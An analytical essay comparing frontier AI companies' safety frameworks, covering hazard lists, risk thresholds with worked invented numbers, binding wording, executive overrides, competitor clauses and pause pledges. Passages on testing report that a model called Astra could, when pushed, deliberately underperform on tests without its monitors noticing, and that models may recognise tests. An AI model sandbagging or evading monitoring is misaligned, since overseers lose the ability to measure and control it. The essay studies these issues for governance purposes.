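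Mowshowitz also objected to a less visible change, that the 2025 version drops the dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk. OpenAI had promised this workstream in 2023, when it admitted that its tracked categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI still consults outside experts, and it reviews its categories periodically or when it learns something significant. But Mowshowitz points out that revising the framework once a danger becomes known is quite different from treating unknown dangers as a threat in their own right.

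In the petroleum industry, investigations of accidents and near misses include procedures for identifying and documenting previously unknown risks, according to Collman and colleagues. AI companies could write similar procedures into their frameworks. METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), based on the European code of practice, names four hazards and includes a step for identifying any others.

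### Whether a short list focuses effort

Companies can reply that a short list lets them concentrate on the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the five criteria as a way to choose which capabilities to prepare for in advance. Each tracked category needs a threat model, tests for every major release and safeguards that are ready in time, so a company that tracked 20 categories might handle all of them badly.

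OpenAI's own revision offers some support for this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, found the new structure more sensible and the treatment of misaligned AI inside the company much better. But it also judged the framework to be, in effect, "not much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. There is also no evidence that OpenAI had to drop persuasion to make these improvements.

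A company can also focus on some hazards without leaving out the others. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it too addresses risks in proportion to their severity, and its list includes all four of SaferAI's main hazards. A company can assign most of its staff to work on biological weapons and cyberattacks, run a small test for persuasion with each release, and add more testing if the results get worse.

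The reply also assumes that the hazards left on the list are the worst ones. OpenAI's test can't guarantee this, because it can exclude a hazard for being hard to measure. The length of the list also depends heavily on the severity threshold a company sets. In its Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, OpenAI includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The threshold in its Preparedness Framework is far higher, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

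Limited resources are a good reason for a company to spend more on some hazards than on others, but not to ignore a hazard that could be catastrophic.

### Reasoned exclusions and bare mentions

The Frontier Governance Framework also names some hazards but adds little about them. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as one of four categories, but sets out three tiers of risk for each of the other three and none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The framework includes nuclear and radiological weapons in CBRN, but the two higher CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI repeats almost word for word its 2025 explanation for demoting them.

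If the rater accepts self-improvement as part of loss of control, a yes/no count on SaferAI's short list of four hazards would give OpenAI 75% for the Preparedness Framework and 100% for the Frontier Governance Framework. The extra 25 points come from a hazard that the Frontier Governance Framework lists without setting a threshold.

A well-reasoned exclusion should score higher than a mention like this, because outsiders can test the reason. If a company says that a hazard is unlikely because attackers can't get the materials, experts can check that claim now and again a year later. The company should give a reason that concerns the size of the risk, cite evidence for it, and say what would make it reconsider. OpenAI's exclusion of nuclear weapons partly meets this standard. Cohere's mostly doesn't, since it criticises the research without estimating the risk or saying what evidence would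 be enough.

Raters should be strict about a company's reasons for excluding a hazard. A company can write plausible reasons almost as easily as it can mention the hazard, and a generous rater would encourage companies to explain away whatever is expensive to address. Even an excellent reason should earn less than a working threshold and safeguard, unless it shows that the risk is negligible. By this standard, OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion in 2025 and its mention of manipulation in 2026 deserve about the same low score, because in both documents OpenAI relies mainly on catching misuse after release.

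## Thresholds that trigger action

A threshold is useful only if outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it, what the company must then do, and why that response would be enough. A complete commitment therefore links the company's risk tolerance to a capability threshold and a safeguard threshold, and includes an argument that the safeguards would keep risk within that tolerance if a model crossed the capability threshold.

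Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for stating the risk tolerance. A company that doesn't state one still decides how much risk is acceptable through its choice of safeguards, which makes the decision hard for outsiders to question. A stated tolerance also lets outsiders check later versions against it to see whether the company has lowered its standards.

### A complete chain with invented numbers

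None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study had published a complete chain, so every number in this example is invented. Suppose a company worries that criminals will use its model for a cyberattack that does at least $1 billion of damage. It decides to accept at most one such attack every 100 years, or 0.01 a year. This risk tolerance has both a severity and a probability.

The company then builds 20 copies of well-protected corporate networks. It sets its capability threshold at breaking into five of them without human help. Its experts estimate that 20 criminal groups a year would try to use a model this capable for a major attack, and that each group would have a 1% chance of success if it had full use of the model. The expected number of attacks per year, R, is:

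R = N × s × b

Here N is the number of groups, s is the chance that a group with full use of the model succeeds, and b is the share of groups that get past the company's safeguards. Without safeguards, b is 1, so R is 20 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.2 attacks a year. That is one attack every five years, or 20 times the tolerance.

The safeguards therefore have to stop at least 95% of the groups. The company will hire skilled attackers to test the safeguards, and it sets its safeguard threshold at no more than 5% of them getting through. This calculation and the evidence for its numbers make up the argument that the two thresholds together keep risk within the tolerance.

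An outsider can now dispute the company's specific assumptions. A police agency, for example, might think that 100 groups would try, in which case R rises to 0.05 and the safeguards must let through no more than 1%. The number of groups could also grow as AI gets cheaper, so a pair of thresholds can become too weak even if the model stays the same.

The calculation so far assumes that the company's test always works. Let m be the chance that the company wrongly concludes that a model is below the capability threshold and releases it without safeguards. Then:

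R = N × s × (m + (1 − m) × b)

If m is 10%, R is 0.029, almost three times the tolerance. Better safeguards can't fix this, because the cases the test misses contribute 0.02 by themselves. The company would have to improve the test or lower the capability threshold, perhaps to three networks, so that a model somewhat more capable than it appeared in the test still gets safeguards. Stelling and colleagues recommend such safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

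### Which links the companies supply

SaferAI's dimension for risk analysis and evaluation covers this chain. OpenAI scored highest with 28%, followed by Meta (27%) and then Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (21% each). The median was 17% and Cohere was last with 5%.

The table shows the results for each link. Stelling and colleagues score separate safeguard thresholds for security against model theft, protection against misuse, and protection against loss of control.

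| Link in the chain | Leading company | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance in words | Meta (75%) | Four companies below 25% |
| Risk tolerance as severity and probability | Meta, OpenAI and Magic (10%) | No company states both |
| Capability threshold in words | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (50%) | Google DeepMind at 25% |
| Capability threshold in numbers | OpenAI | Eight companies at 10% or less |
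| Security threshold in words | G42 (90%) | OpenAI lowest, at 10% |
| Security threshold in numbers | Google DeepMind (50%) | Ten companies at 0% |
| Misuse safeguard threshold in words | OpenAI (75%) | Meta at 10% |
| Misuse safeguard threshold in numbers | None | No company above 10% |
| Loss-of-control safeguard threshold | OpenAI (50%) | Eight companies at 0% |
| Argument that the pair keeps risk within tolerance | Google DeepMind (50%) | Nine companies at 10% or less |

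The peer ceiling of 28% for this dimension, the lowest of the four, looks too low. It equals OpenAI's own score, which would mean that no company beat OpenAI on any criterion. But Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 22% for risk tolerance overall and OpenAI 16%, and G42 scored far higher than OpenAI on security thresholds. OpenAI has more to learn from its peers here than the ceiling suggests. The general finding still holds, since no company scored well on the numerical links.

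Most companies describe the harm they want to prevent. Meta's framework lists specific outcomes for each hazard, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. For misuse, xAI gives a figure of more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. But xAI gives no probability, so nobody can tell whether it would accept a one in ten chance of such an attack or only one in a million. It also sets no tolerance for loss of control.

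Google DeepMind scored only 10% for describing its risk tolerance in words. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define "heightened risk" or "severe harm". NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and how easily a problem can be observed, but it doesn't seem to apply the formula to specific harm scenarios. Almost no company sought outside guidance on how much risk to accept, although most of the people who would bear the risk are outside the company.

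In May 2026 OpenAI came closer to stating a full risk tolerance in its Frontier Governance Framework. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, but it doesn't say what probability of harm it would accept. OpenAI evidently thinks these risks can be estimated, at least roughly, but outsiders still can't compare its estimates with a limit.

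### Safeguard thresholds and the Astra release

Companies have written better safeguard thresholds for the theft of their models than for misuse. G42 requires that malicious individuals and organisations, even state-sponsored ones, be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. Google DeepMind uses security levels from the research organisation RAND and explains why each capability threshold needs the level it has chosen. According to Stelling and colleagues, this explanation is the closest any company comes to arguing that a pair of thresholds is adequate.

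For misuse, OpenAI names three targets: resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), monitoring that detects harmful use, and access restrictions based on trust. Anthropic's version 2.2 required that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Both aims are sensible, but Stelling and colleagues were looking for more specific thresholds, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and found no company that set one.

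Astra crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, a level for which *Preparedness Framework* version 2 has no safeguard standard. OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in 2025 that the company still had to work out its response. OpenAI was therefore deciding how much protection would be enough while preparing the model for release.

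On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The safeguards had to "robustly prevent" criminals from using the model to attack well-protected systems, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

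A refusal rate also measures the share of requests refused, while the safeguard threshold in the invented example concerns the share of attackers who get through. The 91.5% refusal rate can't be converted into that share without further tests. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other protections behind the model's refusals.

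In August, OpenAI announced that it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying model activity during training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An auditor could easily check whether staff met these deadlines, but would find it harder to measure how much dangerous activity the monitors miss.

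Anthropic has moved further towards the final step, which is to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic could deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the company had put the required safeguards in place. The current version calls for regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the company's case on misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) into separate claims so that critics can challenge each one.

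These claims mostly give likelihoods in words rather than numbers. Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, unknown and pervasive misalignment, and "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent a catastrophe if they did. Reading these phrases as 1% and 80% gives a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from this source, while 5% and 60% gives 2%, ten times as high. Both readings are reasonable, so readers can't tell from the report whether the risk meets any particular tolerance.

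### From "meaningful" to measurable

The first capability thresholds were very vague. In *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists criticised Anthropic's original phrase "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" and OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance" because reasonable people would disagree about when a model had reached either threshold. It asked the companies to quantify their thresholds where possible and to state the risk they would accept in terms of likelihood and severity.

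OpenAI tightened the wording of its risk thresholds in 2025. *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company also dropped its "low" and "medium" levels, leaving only High and Critical, which require extra safeguards. A model now rates High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the assistance against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

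With these details, researchers could give some novices the model and others only the older tools, and compare how far each group gets with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. The fixed year also keeps the baseline from rising as AI improves. But the threshold doesn't specify how large an improvement counts as meaningful. If the model raised the novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, raters might disagree about whether that was enough, because the rate had doubled but nine in ten novices still failed. OpenAI reused this wording in its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework.

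Meta's 2025 framework ties its thresholds to threat scenarios, which describe how an attack would unfold. One scenario is the fully automated takeover of a corporate network that has all current security updates and follows best security practices. The attacker steals company secrets or demands a ransom, either quickly or for much less than criminals would charge. This is considerably more specific than "meaningful" assistance because testers can build such a network and see whether the model breaks in, although Meta doesn't quantify the speed or the saving.

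Meta's most serious threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If attackers could already do the same with a competitor's model, Meta's model might not cross the threshold, no matter how dangerous it was. An outsider would also have to test competitors' models to know whether Meta had kept its promise.

xAI's figure of one hundred deaths or $1 billion looks more precise than Meta's scenario but is less useful as a trigger, because it measures harm. A tester can't observe a billion dollars of damage before release. Someone has to work out which abilities would make that damage likely, and then design a test for them. xAI's draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, but, as Stelling and colleagues note, the company removed them from the final version of August 2025, a month after it released a model, Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests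 exceeded them.

OpenAI's category for AI self-improvement has one of the most measurable thresholds. A model is Critical if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up this pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate.

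The threshold is clear but slow to detect. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would go through about three generations of models before it could confirm that the pace had lasted three months. The framework calls this a lagging indicator and includes a leading one as an alternative, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The company might notice such an agent much sooner, but people could argue for a long time over whether a given model qualified.

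The latest version of the *Preparedness Framework* keeps this threshold, but OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework omits the one-fifth figure. Its highest tier for loss of control instead describes a model that is better than top experts at most complex projects and can hide from monitoring. OpenAI's most precise threshold therefore appears only in its voluntary document.

Anthropic also measures automated AI research by the pace of progress, and revised this threshold in 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the current test as whether AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, a lower bar than OpenAI's fivefold increase. On November 10, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, though it had not observed the doubling in current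 ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic was also being cautious, since waiting for proof would have meant acting late. But outsiders can't easily check a company's claim, based on its own forecasts, that a threshold has been met. They would have had the same difficulty if Anthropic had forecast slower progress and said nothing.

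### What a test can show

It is much easier to show by testing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a protected network clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may have been given poor prompts or tools, and a more patient criminal might succeed with the same model. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which is largely about this asymmetry, Collman and colleagues argue that test results give a lower bound on a model's abilities, and that companies make a dangerous mistake when they treat them as an upper bound.

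To show how often companies leave out qualifications, Collman and colleagues take sentences from the frameworks and add the words they think are missing. Google DeepMind, for instance, described its protections for models that "pose risks of severe harm". Collman and colleagues change this to models that "we assess to" pose such risks, because the safeguards start only when the company notices the danger. If its tests miss a dangerous ability, the company can follow its framework and still release the model without protection.

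They want companies to estimate the chances of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, to detect it, and to protect against it, and then to estimate the remaining risk. In the invented example, m is the chance of failing to detect the ability, and a value of 10% was enough to push the risk above the company's tolerance however well the safeguards worked. None of the five frameworks they reviewed had a process for producing such estimates.

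Their criticism is partly out of date, because they reviewed frameworks from early 2025 and, in OpenAI's case, from December 2023. OpenAI now says that it treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It did this with Astra in August 2026, more than three weeks before it was sure. This rule considerably reduces the chance of missing a danger, but someone at the company still has to decide when a crossing has been ruled out.

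OpenAI's tests of Astra also show how much judgement it takes to decide whether a result meets a threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit known security flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on this version too, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found ways to take over both.

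This is strong evidence of exceptional hacking ability, but the Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a browser and an operating system are only two. OpenAI had to judge whether success against them would carry over to other systems, such as a power station. OpenAI assumed it would, which was the safer assumption, but a company in a hurry could have cited the word "many" and reached the opposite conclusion from the same results.

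A low score is harder to trust when a model can hide its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to, could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. These results show no sign that Astra does this on its own, and the concern hardly applies to its hacking score, because that score was so high. It would apply if a later model scored surprisingly low. Anthropic lists a related limitation in its risk report, that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

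Raters can at least check how seriously a company takes these problems in its framework. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for explaining how it draws out a model's full abilities, and Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, but five companies scored 0%. A precise threshold is also of little use if the company has no schedule for checking whether a model has reached it. For testing frequency, Anthropic got 100% for setting intervals in both time and computing power, and Naver got 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less.

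### Whether numbers make a threshold better

A company can set a precise threshold that is far too high. In the invented example, it could raise the capability threshold from 5 networks to 18 without making its text less clear. SaferAI's method would not detect this, since it doesn't measure the quality of a process. A high score on thresholds is therefore weak evidence that the thresholds are safe.

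A vague threshold can be too high without anyone outside the company being able to tell. If the threshold is a number, people can ask why the company chose 18 networks, for example, compare the figure with those of its competitors, and notice if a model passes it. xAI's draft thresholds made this scrutiny possible with Grok 4, which may also be a reason why companies are reluctant to publish such figures. Raters could give full marks for a number only if the company explains how it follows from the risk tolerance.

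A more serious worry is false precision. Nobody knows how many criminal groups would misuse a model or how likely each is to succeed, and multiplying guesses can produce a figure that looks much more reliable than it is. The Federation of American Scientists warned that companies might "check the boxes" instead of judging whether a model is dangerous, and that the boxes could quickly become obsolete.

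Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering requires a number, even if it is a guess, and that a company should update it as it learns more. They cite NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. A company that understands a risk poorly should give a wide range, and readers would learn from the width how uncertain the company is. Collman and colleagues also suspect that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would look alarming. That is hard to prove, and companies could have a more innocent reason, such as embarrassment at how rough their estimates are.

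The comparison with NASA is only partly convincing. Rocket engineers can test engines many times, but AI companies can't observe repeated catastrophes, so their estimates will be much worse. Even so, publishing a range such as "between 5 and 100 groups" lets others see and criticize a company's uncertainty, which the word "meaningful" hides. The range would also show which number most needs better evidence.

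The risk of box-ticking is smaller if a company uses a measured threshold as a backstop. The company has to act when a model reaches the threshold, but it can also act earlier if its experts are worried or its tests are inconclusive. OpenAI did this with Astra, and Anthropic did something similar in November when it declared its research threshold met before it had observed the doubling.

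## Binding wording, discretion and revisions

A company can set a precise threshold and still leave itself free to do nothing when a model crosses it. How much discretion it keeps depends on the wording around the threshold. Outsiders can judge that wording by asking what action or inaction would break the company's commitment.

### What makes a promise breakable

A company can clearly break a promise only if the promise specifies five things: who acts, on what condition, what they do, by when, and who may waive the duty. In February 2025, for instance, xAI (2025) published a draft framework and said it planned to release an updated version within three months. The final version is dated August 20, six months after the draft. Because xAI had named an action and a deadline, anyone could see that it was late. But it had only written "plan to", so it could reply that its plans had changed.

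The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, contains both firm and discretionary passages. The table compares one of each.

| Element | Testing a new model | Warning governments about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| On what condition | It is about to release a new frontier model outside the company | It judges that a model has crossed a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
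| What it does | Assesses the model against its capability thresholds | "Aims" to share relevant information with appropriate authorities, where this would help safety |
| By when | Before the first release | No deadline |
| Who may waive it | An unnamed "governance function", for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers | Nobody needs to, because aiming is enough |

Google DeepMind would clearly break its commitment if it released a new frontier model to the public without this assessment. The commitment is weaker for later versions of the same model, because the company judges whether an update is capable enough to need a new assessment.

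The passage on warning governments covers about the worst situation in the document, a model that endangers the public without adequate safeguards. Yet Google DeepMind could take a month to decide which authorities were "appropriate" and still say it had aimed to tell them.

A rater shouldn't simply add up the five elements, because one loose element can make the rest ineffective. "The safety team may notify the government within 24 hours" specifies an actor, an action and a deadline, but because of the word "may", a team that never notified anyone would still comply.

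### The Coggins study of OpenAI's framework

Coggins and colleagues examined OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework with a scale from affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do and how strongly it steers them. A rule can allow an action, encourage or discourage it, request it, or demand or refuse it, in rising order of strength. For example, a sign asking drivers to slow down is a request, while a locked gate is a refusal because drivers can't get around it.

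The study covers both breadth and depth because it also applies the scale to the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. It found that OpenAI only requests evaluation even in the three subdomains it prioritised. OpenAI requests research in another three and only allows evaluation in the other 18. It demands evaluation in none, so a count of firm duties would give it zero.

The zero counts less against the framework than it seems to. Coggins and colleagues give it partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which cannot force anyone to do anything. By that standard, no company's framework could contain a demand, however strict its wording, so the top of the scale can't separate a strong framework from a weak one.

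They also go too far in concluding that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. They infer this from OpenAI's decision to drop the "low" and "medium" labels, which OpenAI said had not affected how it operated. If so, dropping them left OpenAI about as free to release such models as before, and "allows" would be fairer than "encourages".

The more useful part of the study is its list of who can do what. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses makes the final decision. This person also appoints the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommends safeguards, and decides what resources the safety work gets. The chief executive can reject the group's recommendations or decide without it, since the group cannot "filibuster". Coggins and colleagues put only this passage in the strongest category, as a refusal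 to let the group block the chief executive, so OpenAI's firmest wording protects an executive's freedom to act.

### Executive override

A committee of OpenAI's board can review the chief executive's decisions, ask for reports and, "where necessary", reverse a decision. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for this committee and 90% for the Safety Advisory Group. Coggins and colleagues are much less impressed, and point out that the board publicly tried and failed to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, to account in 2023. They also say that Altman co-leads the committee, but they cite the 2024 announcement of its first members, and he left the committee that September.

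Both groups could be right about the board, because a formal power to reverse a decision is worth recording even if the directors might not dare to use it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. But someone has to make the final decision, and a chief executive could also use an override to hold back a model that the group considered safe. A one-way rule would preserve that option by letting the chief executive delay a release or add safeguards alone, while requiring the board committee's consent for weaker safeguards than the group had recommended.

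OpenAI could also promise to disclose each time it overrides the group's advice. It already commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases, as Stelling and colleagues note, but it could do so without revealing that the group had advised against the release.

Other companies assign the decision to different people or bodies. Naver gives it to the board or the board's risk management committee. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework left it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw how the company carried out the policy. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) mentions a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, but it describes current practice, and Google could move the decision elsewhere without revising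 its safety framework.

### Competitor clauses

Several companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. OpenAI's clause, which Coggins and colleagues quote, sets fairly strict conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a dangerous system, and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. If the competitor later strengthened its safeguards, OpenAI would have to tighten its own again to stay ahead.

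Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar clause. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

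Google DeepMind's current clause requires less. The company may consider the capabilities and protections of other publicly available models when deciding whether its own safeguards are good enough for release. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. For security against theft, matching the protection of similar models can be enough. The clause does not require the company to announce that a competitor's weakness influenced the decision, or to stay ahead of that competitor.

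This kind of provision was only partly new in version 3.0 of the framework, although Stelling and colleagues describe it as new. Google DeepMind had already written in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had caused no severe harm. It also warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 dropped that broad condition but made competitors' protections a factor in judging whether a model was safe enough to release.

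The reasoning behind these clauses is plausible but often incomplete. Take the invented cyberattack example again, with 20 criminal groups a year, a 1% chance of success for each, and safeguards that let 5% of the groups through. Now suppose that a competitor's equally capable model lets half of the groups through, that every group tries both models, and that success against one set of safeguards is independent of success against the other. The share of groups that gets full use of at least one model is:

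1 − (0.95 × 0.5) = 52.5%

That gives 0.105 major attacks a year. If the company relaxes its safeguards to match the competitor's, the share rises to 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75%, and the number of attacks rises to 0.15 a year. The relaxation adds 0.045 attacks a year, more than four times the company's tolerance of 0.01. It would add none only if the same groups could get past both sets of safeguards. A company that relies on a competitor's weakness should therefore show how far the two groups of successful attackers overlap.

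These clauses can also lower standards across the industry. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline against which others measure themselves. They also report the opposite concern, from the Frontier Model Forum, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's conditions are a reasonable compromise because they let the company respond to a reckless competitor without lowering its own standards as far.

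### Google DeepMind's revisions

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which replaced version 2.0 in September 2025, is broader than its predecessor and, in several places, vaguer. The company announced it as its "most comprehensive approach yet" to severe risks. The new version added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, which raised its coverage score on SaferAI's short list of four hazards from 75% to 100%. It also dropped several details that outsiders could have used to check the company's conduct, and version 3.1 restored few of them.

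| Subject | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Exploratory threshold | Kept |
| AI research threshold | Progress speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Progress speeds up substantially from "historical rates" | Unchanged |
| Cyberattack thresholds | Two, one with a tenfold cut in attackers' costs | One, with no number | Unchanged |
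| Who approves the response | Three councils, named as examples | "Appropriate governance function" | Same phrase |
| Pausing | Response "may involve" a hold on release or development | Sentence removed | Not restored |
| Safety case after release | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | "May be updated" |
| Review before internal use of models past an AI research threshold | Not required | Required for large-scale use | Required for high-risk use |

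The "2x" in the AI research threshold was only an example, so Google DeepMind had never promised to act at exactly that pace. But outsiders could cite the figure. If AI progress had reached three times its 2020–2024 rate, the company could hardly have said that the threshold was still far off. The phrase "historical rates" could refer to almost any period, and the average will rise if a company keeps including recent years.

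A change in tense may matter even more than the missing number. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development that much. In version 3.0, it must already have been used that way, so a model that could double the pace of research doesn't reach the threshold until it has been used to do so.

The revision of the cyberattack thresholds also narrowed what Google DeepMind watches for. Version 2.0 had one threshold for making attacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper, and another for helping with high-impact attacks. Google DeepMind kept only a threshold for high-impact attacks. A yes/no count would not show this change, because cyberattacks are still on the list. The new threshold is stricter in one way, though, because it compares attackers who have the model with attackers who have no generative AI. Version 2.0 used the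 AI tools of 2024 as the baseline for high-impact attacks, so the same model would have seemed less helpful.

The loss of the councils' names matters less than it seems to, because Google DeepMind had introduced them with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", which left it free to send a decision to another body. But it had also required one of them, the AGI Safety Council, to periodically review how the company was implementing the framework, and in version 3.0 it named no one for that job. The governance section it added in version 3.1 describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated" but doesn't identify who holds them.

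Other changes made the framework stronger. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has required a safety case (a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable) before large-scale or high-risk internal use of a model that has crossed one of its AI research thresholds. Version 2.0 required one only before general release, although a model that speeds up AI research could do much of its harm inside the company.

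Version 3.1 also tightened some wording. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind introduced its conditions for accepting a risk with "if, for example", which left room for unlisted conditions, but it shortened this to "if" in version 3.1. It had also labelled the whole section on misaligned AI "illustrative only" in version 3.0. In version 3.1, it promises periodic risk assessments once it can no longer rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control, and further safeguards if an assessment shows that the risk from internal use is unacceptable without them.

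Google DeepMind rarely explains these changes, so outsiders have little to help them tell whether a change reflects learning or retreat. It did explain removing a category called autonomy in version 2.0, noting that other parts of the framework now covered most of the advanced risk. It gave no explanation for dropping "2x" in version 3.0. Version 3.1 was the only version without a press release, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

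### xAI's change from "would" to "may"

Stelling and colleagues found an even clearer loosening at xAI. The company used "would" for its commitments in its February 2025 draft but "may" throughout the final version in August. In the draft, xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but in the final version it wrote only "we may notify". It also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards.

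xAI (2025) opens the August document by describing its contents as thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". This discretion covers the whole framework, including any passages that look firm on their own. An auditor who only counted hazards would have missed the change, because xAI addressed two major categories of risk in both versions.

The draft was not a strong promise, because it applied only to models that xAI had not begun to develop and so required nothing of the company at the time. The August wording is therefore better evidence of what xAI was willing to commit to once the framework covered real products.

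In December, xAI (2025) replaced this document with a new framework focused on how models behave, including how easily people can abuse them and whether they tend to deceive users. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 3, 2026, still found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI (2026) published another version on June 30, too late for that assessment.

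### Pause commitments

A company probably gives up more by promising to pause than by making any other promise in a safety framework, and most companies hedge this one with phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic was an exception, describing its framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safety and security measures would keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026, it removed its unilateral pause commitments in version 3.0 of the framework.

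Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's change, for which it published extensive reasons, with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also argued that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk.

Removing the old pledge was a major change, even though the competitor clause already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards. Before, if a model had crossed a threshold and Anthropic kept training it without the required safeguards, outsiders could have called that a breach. Now they can dispute the reasoning in Anthropic's regular risk reports, but they have much weaker grounds for alleging a breach if the company disagrees and continues.

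In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the best grade of the nine companies, so the pause pledge was not their only criterion.

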